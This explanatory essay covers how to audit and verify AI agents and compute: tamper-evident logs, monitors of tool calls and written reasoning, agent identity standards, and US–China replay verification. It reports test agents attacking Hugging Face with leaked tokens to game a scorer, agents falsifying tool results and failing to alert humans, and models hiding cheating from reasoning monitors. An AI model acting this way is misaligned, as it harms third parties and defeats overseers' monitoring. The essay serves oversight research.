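An auditor can ask employees what they did last month, but has to rely mainly on records when an agent did the work. Proving which model the agent used doesn't fully explain what happened. Suppose a company uses the approved model as an agent that pays invoices. Replay might show that this model wrote a command to pay €9,000 to a stranger, but not whether the bank made the payment, who had allowed the agent to spend that much, or whether the invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to pay.

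Besides its weights, an agent's conduct depends on:

- the tools it can use
- its permissions
- its instructions
- its memory, such as notes from earlier tasks
- messages from other agents.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given the agents separate cybersecurity exercises and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Contact with other agents made a large difference, so testing one copy of the model on its own might never have revealed this behaviour.

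### What a usable record contains

For the invoice agent, a usable record might look like this:

| Item | Example | Question it helps answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | Agent 4471, started on 3 March at 09:00 | Which of many copies acted? |
| Responsible person | The head of accounts | Who has to answer for it? |
| Model and software | Hash of the weights, version of the agent program | What was running? |
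| Instructions and inputs | "Pay approved invoices", and the text of each invoice | What did someone ask it to do? |
| Permissions | Up to €500 per payment, from one account | Was it allowed to do this? |
| Each tool call and its result | "Pay €40 to supplier 17" at 09:12, and the bank's reply | What did it try, and what happened? |

Each agent needs its own credential, the digital key or password that it shows to other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many of its research workloads shared one credential by design. A service that receives the same credential from thousands of agents can't use it to tell them apart.

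The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the record. In a response to the US standards agency NIST, Project Navi proposes dividing the system into an untrusted agent, a well-protected broker and a separate program that carries out approved actions. If the broker keeps the record, the agent would have to break into the broker to edit it.

### Three entries in a chain

Each entry in a log can include a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an entry later affects every hash after it. As a simplified example, suppose a payment log starts with a code of 0 and computes each new code by tripling the previous one, adding the payment amount, and keeping only the last two digits.

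| Entry | Original log | Code | Altered log | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pay €40 | 40 | Pay €40 | 40 |
| 2 | Pay €25 | 45 | Pay €15 | 35 |
| 3 | Pay €90 | 25 | Pay €90 | 95 |

If the company gives the verifier the final code, 25, on the day of the payments, it can't later change the second payment to €15 without producing a different final code. With codes this simple, the company could easily find another set of payments that also ends in 25, but a real hash function makes that impractical. The verifier needs to receive the final code before anyone alters the log. Otherwise, the company could change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

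Suppose the agent also paid €500 through a tool that doesn't write to the log. The three codes are still 40, 45 and 25, so the chain passes verification. The verifier needs a second record, such as the bank statement, to find the missing payment.

A hash chain also preserves entries that were false when they were recorded. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which agents had falsified tool calls. In one, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. If OpenAI had hashed these transcripts as the agents produced them, the hashes would still have matched.

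### Monitoring actions, traffic and reasoning

A verifier can monitor an agent's tool calls, its network traffic or the reasoning it writes down before acting.

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls and results | Commands, changed files and payments | The purpose of an action, and anything done outside the recorded tools |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, even if the agent's log is false | The contents of encrypted messages, and activity within one machine |
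| Written reasoning | Plans and motives, sometimes before the agent acts | Motives that the agent didn't write down |

OpenAI reports that a security tool flagged unusual activity inside its research network on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board, but advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On 27 June, staff needed a rule that required them to stop the test. A better sensor might not have helped, because they already had an alert and a roughly correct explanation.

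The agents' written reasoning was more revealing. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A monitor that read this in time would have had good grounds to pause the agent. OpenAI now plans to monitor written reasoning more widely. It also says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe, but they weren't active in the tests.

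Agents may be less open in their reasoning if they expect a monitor to read it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the test's scorer and found none, but the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read that reasoning.

Earlier experiments also found gaps. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. Both experiments used older models, so the 25% figure may not apply to current ones. But the warnings from Korbak, the dismissed OpenAI researcher, suggest the problem remains.

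A plan to break into another company in an agent's reasoning is a strong reason to intervene, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. A monitor should compare the reasoning with the agent's actions, and the developer should avoid training the model to produce reasoning that passes the monitor's checks.

### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

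Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had two main sets of records:

- 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning.

They couldn't query the internal research model behind most of the activity, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

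The investigators first had to work out whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had initially given them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and a larger check suggested that these transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

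OpenAI then broadened the search to any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and the probable author of six more. Because only one of the 100 remained untraced, they could be 95% confident that the missing agents wrote less than about 5% of the messages.

Many of the transcripts still had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Two of the 100 messages came from an agent whose machine had reset, erasing that part of its transcript. The agent later wrote that it didn't remember sending them. The gap was visible only because the message board was a separate record.

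The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen a clock, then used them to estimate the times in between. When they tested this method on known times that they had hidden, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, so the order of two actions close together could still be uncertain.

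Nobody could read all this material in six days. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people and trying to warn a human.

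They concluded that about 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked. Many of the exercises were impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass them anyway. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a serious weakness. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". Investigators could repeat the analysis with another developer's model and plant known cases to see how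 many it finds.

Some questions remained open:

- **Did agents alter the message board?** Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained the access they would have needed.
- **Did subtler false tool calls escape notice?** The investigators found none, but a successful falsification might leave no visible trace.
- **Why did many agents stop at the same moment on 12 July?** Several of the attack's main coordinators were among them, so it is unclear what they would have done next.
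- **What in the training caused this behaviour?** OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave this question out.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants future investigations to cover the last question and to test whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects that to take weeks or months.

OpenAI could also redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page called the terms too restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

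Outsiders with only public records can learn much less. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts that agents left on public wikis in what seems to be a separate incident. The posts show agents sharing answers to a timed task. But the analysts couldn't read the agents' reasoning, weren't sure whether the task was for training or testing, and couldn't recover some deleted pages. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, but the posts alone can't confirm this because anyone could make the same claim.

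### How one agent can verify another

On 13 July, an agent on OpenAI's message board reported that it had accidentally impersonated another agent. Some agents then began signing their messages. At least 19 published public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day.

These signatures could show that two messages came from the same keyholder, but not who the keyholder was, because no trusted party had vouched for the keys. One agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

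Suppose company A's buying agent wants to order paper from company B's selling agent. A safer exchange could go like this:

1. B's agent sends a fresh random number, and A's agent signs it. A certificate from company A confirms that the key belongs to agent 4471 and names the responsible department.
2. A's agent sends an attestation report containing the hashes of its model and software. The report must cover the same key, or company A could attest one machine and use another.
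3. A's agent presents a permission signed by company A, which lets it spend up to €5,000 on paper until Friday.
4. B's system checks all three and asks whether company A has withdrawn the permission. Both sides log the order.

An ordinary program should do these checks, because a language model might skip one.

Agents could exceed the limit if they can pass on their authority. If the buying agent lets two helpers spend €5,000 each, they could spend €10,000 between them. To prevent this, company A could keep one shared budget and subtract each order before approving the next.

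An agent can pass every check and still make a bad purchase, perhaps because a website contained text designed to mislead it. A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody can tell why the agent made the mistake.

### Agent identity standards

Much of this exchange could use existing identity standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes a project to adapt such standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision.

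A comment letter from astral100 (2026) supports the paper's focus on the first three standards below, which suit a company's internal systems, and recommends adding the fourth for agents on open networks.

| Standard | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | That a token allows certain actions on a service | Whether the right agent is using the token, unless the service ties it to a key |
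| OpenID Connect (OIDC) | Which user signed in, according to a login provider | Whether the user or their agent made a particular request |
| SPIFFE, with its software SPIRE | Which program is making a request, using a short-lived identity document | Who told the program to act |
| Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) | That someone controls the key for an identifier, without a central issuer | Who that someone is, unless a trusted party vouches for them |

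Company A could, for example, use SPIFFE to identify the agent's program and OAuth to limit what the agent may do. It would still need attestation to show which weights the agent is using, and a log to show what the agent did.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why a valid token isn't enough to establish that an agent is authorized to use it. OpenAI's agents got in partly by using Hugging Face users' tokens that were publicly visible on the internet. The tokens were genuine, but their owners hadn't given them to the agents.

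NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) says the concept paper received over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo's conference session on the next steps was scheduled for 10 November.

### Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Company B can use identity and permissions to check whom it is dealing with, but not whether A's agent will keep an agreement. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies what happens if each side can read the other's program before acting.

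His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. In this version, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

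Tennenholtz lets each player submit a program that receives the text of both programs before it chooses. Suppose both submit this one:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by switching, and the pair is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

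This program is fragile, since one extra space in the other program would make it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) offers a more flexible one. It cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 runs on average, one cooperates immediately and the rest copy it. Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time against one that always defects.

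Unlike the text of Tennenholtz's program, an AI agent's weights don't contain everything that determines its choice. Two agents with identical weights may have different instructions, one to cooperate and the other to cheat whenever cheating would benefit it. To do what Tennenholtz's program does, agents would have to compare their instructions, memory, software and random seeds as well as hashes of their weights.

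Even a complete match wouldn't show that two agents will cooperate, since two copies of an agent that always defects also match. Anyone can read the line in Tennenholtz's program that makes it cooperate with its copy, but nobody can yet read a neural network's billions of weights reliably enough to find out whether it will do the same. Company B could test A's model in 1,000 practice games, but the model might detect that they are tests and behave differently. Simulating A's actual agent would be more informative, but B would need the agent's private instructions and memory.

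The two companies could instead put the bargain into a short program that both can read, and run it on a machine that both can check by attestation. For the paper order, the program could hold company A's payment until the delivery firm confirms that the paper has arrived. Neither agent would then have to predict what the other's weights will do, although both companies would have to trust the delivery firm's confirmation.

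## Verification between rivals who do not trust each other

Suppose the US and China agree to run only AI models that have passed an agreed safety test. Each country is then both a prover and a verifier. China has to check American data centres and the US has to check Chinese ones, but neither trusts the other's chips or wants foreign inspectors to copy its models.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which both countries would run their own verification efforts, built on their intelligence agencies, alongside a shared technical body. It also borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that neither side will interfere with the other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

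The methods could fit together like this, with each country in both roles:

| Question | What the prover supplies | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where are the chips? | A registry of chips and sites | Inspects random chips and uses intelligence to look for hidden sites |
| What passed through each site's cables? | Access for network taps, and stored copies of the traffic | Collects hashes and looks for untapped cables |
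| Did the declared workloads produce that traffic? | Weights and records, inside a sealed room | Replays a random sample |
| Did the chips do anything else? | Power readings and access to staff | Compares declared work with the chips' capacity, and interviews staff |

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes the two middle rows in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Suppose a clerk in Ohio asks an approved model to summarise a contract.

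1. The request and the answer pass through a tap. The tap can't distinguish them from file transfers or other customers' traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in pieces, and both countries receive the hashes. It doesn't send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could hide a message. Each country notes when the hashes arrive instead.
3. The American operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes covers.
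4. Weeks later, China picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the clerk's request. The operator sends the stored data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. Three computers in the room, one from each country and one from a third party, check the data against the hashes and replay the request.
6. Each computer checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the clerk used it for a forbidden purpose.
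7. If the three verdicts match, the result leaves the room. If everything is in order, the result may contain only the hashes that China asked about. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

The replay needs fast chips, which are hard to secure. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted device gives the fast machine the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a hacked machine can't copy that output to fake a match.

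A check can end without a clean result in three ways:

- **The data is missing or doesn't match its hash.** The prover fails outright. Honest operators would need good backups, because a broken hard drive could have the same effect.
- **The replay gives a different output.** The operator may have run something else or recorded the wrong settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.
- **The computers disagree.** No result leaves the room, and the two sides have to investigate.

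The working draft leaves open how the parties should investigate a failed replay, partly because this is a political question. But the scheme depends on the answer, since replays will sometimes fail even when the prover is honest.

### What one alarm means

Under the draft, a verifier would screen millions of workloads a day. Suppose China replays a million American records a day, and one honest record in 100,000 fails to match. That gives ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

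Suppose China also thinks there is a 10% chance that the US is cheating, and that a cheater would hide a violation in one record in a million. The chance that a random record hides a violation is then one in ten million. If replay catches every violation, Bayes' rule gives

chance that an alarm is real = 0.0000001 / (0.0000001 + 0.00001) ≈ 1%

The first number in the brackets is the chance of a real alarm on a random record, and the second is the chance of a false one. About 99 alarms in 100 would be false.

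China could also count the alarms. A cheater would cause about 11 a day instead of 10, which is hard to notice because the daily number typically varies by about three. After 100 days, the total would be around 1,100 instead of 1,000, with a typical variation of only 32. But China would have to know the alarm rate without cheating precisely, and a single software update could change that rate by more than 10%.

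Repeating the replay on fresh computers may help more. If 99% of the false alarms come from faults in the sealed room and disappear on a second try, an alarm that recurs has about a 50% chance of being real. If only half of them disappear, the chance is still only 2%. The false alarms that recur come from the prover's side, where an error in the original computation or in the record of its settings makes every replay fail.

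Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain many of these failures. Baker and colleagues cite studies from 2011 and 2015 that found up to about 30 memory errors per billion device hours. At that rate, one device would have an error about every 3,800 years. Today's AI chips may be less reliable, but it would still be hard to believe a prover who blamed random memory errors for two failures on the same server in a month.

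An alarm is much stronger evidence of cheating if the verifier is looking only for larger violations. Suppose China only worries about cheating that affects at least one record in 1,000. It could replay 3,000 records a day and still have a 95% chance of catching a violation on the first day, with only about 11 false alarms a year. If China still puts the chance of cheating at 10%, about 91% of alarms would be real. Because more checks also produce more false alarms, the two sides should base the number of checks on the size of violation the rule is meant to catch.

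### From an alarm to an accusation

The working draft says the two sides need to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether a suspected violation is a technical error or deliberate cheating. It cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of increasing severity.

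If the clerk's request fails both replays, China could first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both countries, as in some arms control agreements. The operator might discover that it had updated its software on Tuesday but recorded the old version. China can test that explanation by replaying the request with the new version.

If nobody can explain the failure, China could check many more records from the same server or the same week. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar when it finds a discrepancy at a nuclear facility, and sometimes repeats the whole inventory. Such follow-up checks are slow and expensive, which gives the prover a good reason to keep accurate records.

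The next step would reveal more of the prover's secrets. The sealed room could release a few kilobytes of data about the failure instead of just "pass" or "fail", but that data could include an algorithm or customers' information. The two sides could also let people read the operator's declarations, starting with the operator's own staff. Eventually, Chinese inspectors might read American code directly.

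In an extreme case, China could demand that the US switch off some or all of its declared AI clusters during the investigation. The shutdown would stop any violation at those clusters, but it would have a great economic cost, and a hidden site could keep running.

A prover might refuse to cooperate with any of this. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation.

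The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, which can then decide on penalties. This wouldn't work well for an AI agreement between the US and China, because each can veto the Council's decisions. Each country would have to judge for itself whether the evidence justified retaliating or leaving the agreement, and then convince its allies.

### Can a cheater hide among the false alarms?

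A prover might cheat a little and explain away each alarm as a malfunction. As the draft acknowledges, this weakens deterrence.

This strategy works much better for small violations than for large ones. If 1% of American records were violations, a million checks a day would raise 10,000 alarms, far too many to be mistaken for the usual ten.

For smaller violations, the two sides could agree on a maximum number of alarms. The draft proposes a similar limit on faults that could leak information to the verifier. But any limit leaves room to cheat. If the limit were 15 alarms a day and honest operation caused ten, a cheater could risk about five more, or five violations per million records. In a country that handles a billion requests a day, that would be 5,000 forbidden requests, which is far too many for some rules.

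Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations. For example, each alarm that remained unexplained after an investigation might carry 5% of the penalty for a proven violation, so twenty would add up to the full penalty. Honest provers would sometimes be penalized too, so this is fair only if unexplained false alarms are rare.

According to the working draft, verifiers could also re-examine old records with better software. A cheater would then have to guess what future software might detect.

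Other kinds of evidence can make an ambiguous alarm much more convincing. Suppose an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, and an engineer then reports an unapproved model. If such a report is ten times as likely when the prover is cheating as when it is not, the chance rises to 91%, assuming the report and the alarm are independent.

### The nuclear precedent

Amodo gives the Joint Verification Experiment as an example of the cooperation that AI verification needs. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. Estimates from seismic waves depended partly on the local rock, so the scientists compared them with measurements from cables buried near the explosions. In 1990 the two countries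 agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force.

Two countries could do something similar with AI before they sign an agreement. They could, for example, run a small data centre together for a month and plant some violations without telling the people who do the replays. They would learn how many violations the replays caught and how many honest records failed, so they would have a jointly measured false alarm rate instead of arguing about it for the first time during a crisis.

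The comparison with nuclear testing has limits. A large underground explosion is a single event that instruments in other countries can detect, and the treaty limited only its yield. A data centre may run millions of workloads a day, and the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden ones. The Joint Verification Experiment also measured explosions that both sides had announced, so it couldn't show how well the methods would detect cheating.

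AI may be easier to verify than weapons in one respect. Harack points out that a human inspector remembers what they see in a weapons facility, whereas a program can inspect an AI system, and both sides can check the program's code line by line to make sure it releases only the agreed result. They would still have to trust the computers that run the program.

The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that countries accepted intrusive IAEA inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It assumes that countries willing to negotiate limits on AI would take its risks about as seriously. The US government did not take them that seriously in November 2026. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump calling the technology "almost completely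 good" and opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

Governments can change their minds quickly, though. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to fast international cooperation.

### Espionage, surveillance and concentrated power

If investigating an unexplained alarm gives the verifier access to more information, a verifier who wants the prover's secrets has a reason to cause alarms. The third computer in the sealed room could help show which side's computer is at fault. Verifiers might also bribe or recruit inspectors, so the working draft suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other.

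Customers also have reason to worry, because replay requires somebody to store their requests. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for perhaps a few days, or letting large customers store their own. But if operators delete the data that soon, verifiers can't re-examine it years later. As a compromise, the verifier could pick a random sample of hashes early on, so that the operator has to keep only the corresponding data.

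A government could also misuse the screening, because a system that searches requests for fraud or weapons research could just as easily search them for criticism of the government. The list of forbidden uses should therefore be public, and neither government should be able to change it alone.

Verification could also give a few governments a lot of power over everyone else. Under the draft agreement on superintelligence, the shared technical body would pass all its information to the US and China, including what it learned about other members. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing this danger by verifying only large-scale AI.

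### How soon could it work?

Harack thinks companies and governments could start now with confidential computing, which is probably good enough for commercial models. He cites a demonstration in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code they had all inspected on private data from more than one organisation. But he warns against assuming that current products could withstand a serious attack by the US or China. For state secrets, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He expects a robust system to take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

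Baker and colleagues believe that countries could eventually become confident in verification, although the technical methods still need a lot of research.

MIRI's design has the most ambitious timeline. In its working draft, MIRI aims for a system that operators could install in weeks or months, using existing components, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. MIRI says the design should be criticized on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

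Others are more doubtful. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's most pessimistic estimate was for on-chip checks, which MIRI's design doesn't rely on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out a different problem: no method can verify whether an advanced model's military decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. It cites a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five escalated, and most sometimes chose violent or nuclear options. Those models are now old, but replay still can't show what a model would recommend in the next crisis, even if it can show which model advised a general.

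These forecasts differ partly because they cover different tasks. Catching large violations at known data centres seems achievable much sooner than catching small ones or finding every hidden site.

### Pilots and the demand for verification

The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing could provide some of the missing measurements. Amodo's pilot uses DiFR for the replays, which tolerates small numerical differences. Lucid's pilot monitors racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and the government-funded red team has technical authority over its test plan. Amodo's account of the two projects gives no detection or false alarm rates. Amodo also builds this equipment, so the red team's findings should be more informative than the company's optimistic assessment.

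We could learn a lot about false alarms from a small pilot. If it replayed 300,000 honest records without a mismatch, we could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate under those conditions was below one in 100,000. That result would be weaker evidence about a large data centre, where many different models and software versions run side by side.

Some of the demand for these tools comes from the AI industry. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company or country that slows down would want evidence that its rivals are slowing down too.

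The US and China have begun diplomacy on AI, but it does not yet cover this kind of verification. In September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

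Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

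VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

This rule would be unusually hard to verify. Even if a country allowed taps in its military data centres, the taps could only record that a model had recommended an attack, not whether an officer had considered the recommendation or approved it without reading it. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent described, would be an easier place to start. Both countries could run the same safety test on an openly available model and compare results without revealing anything about their own models.
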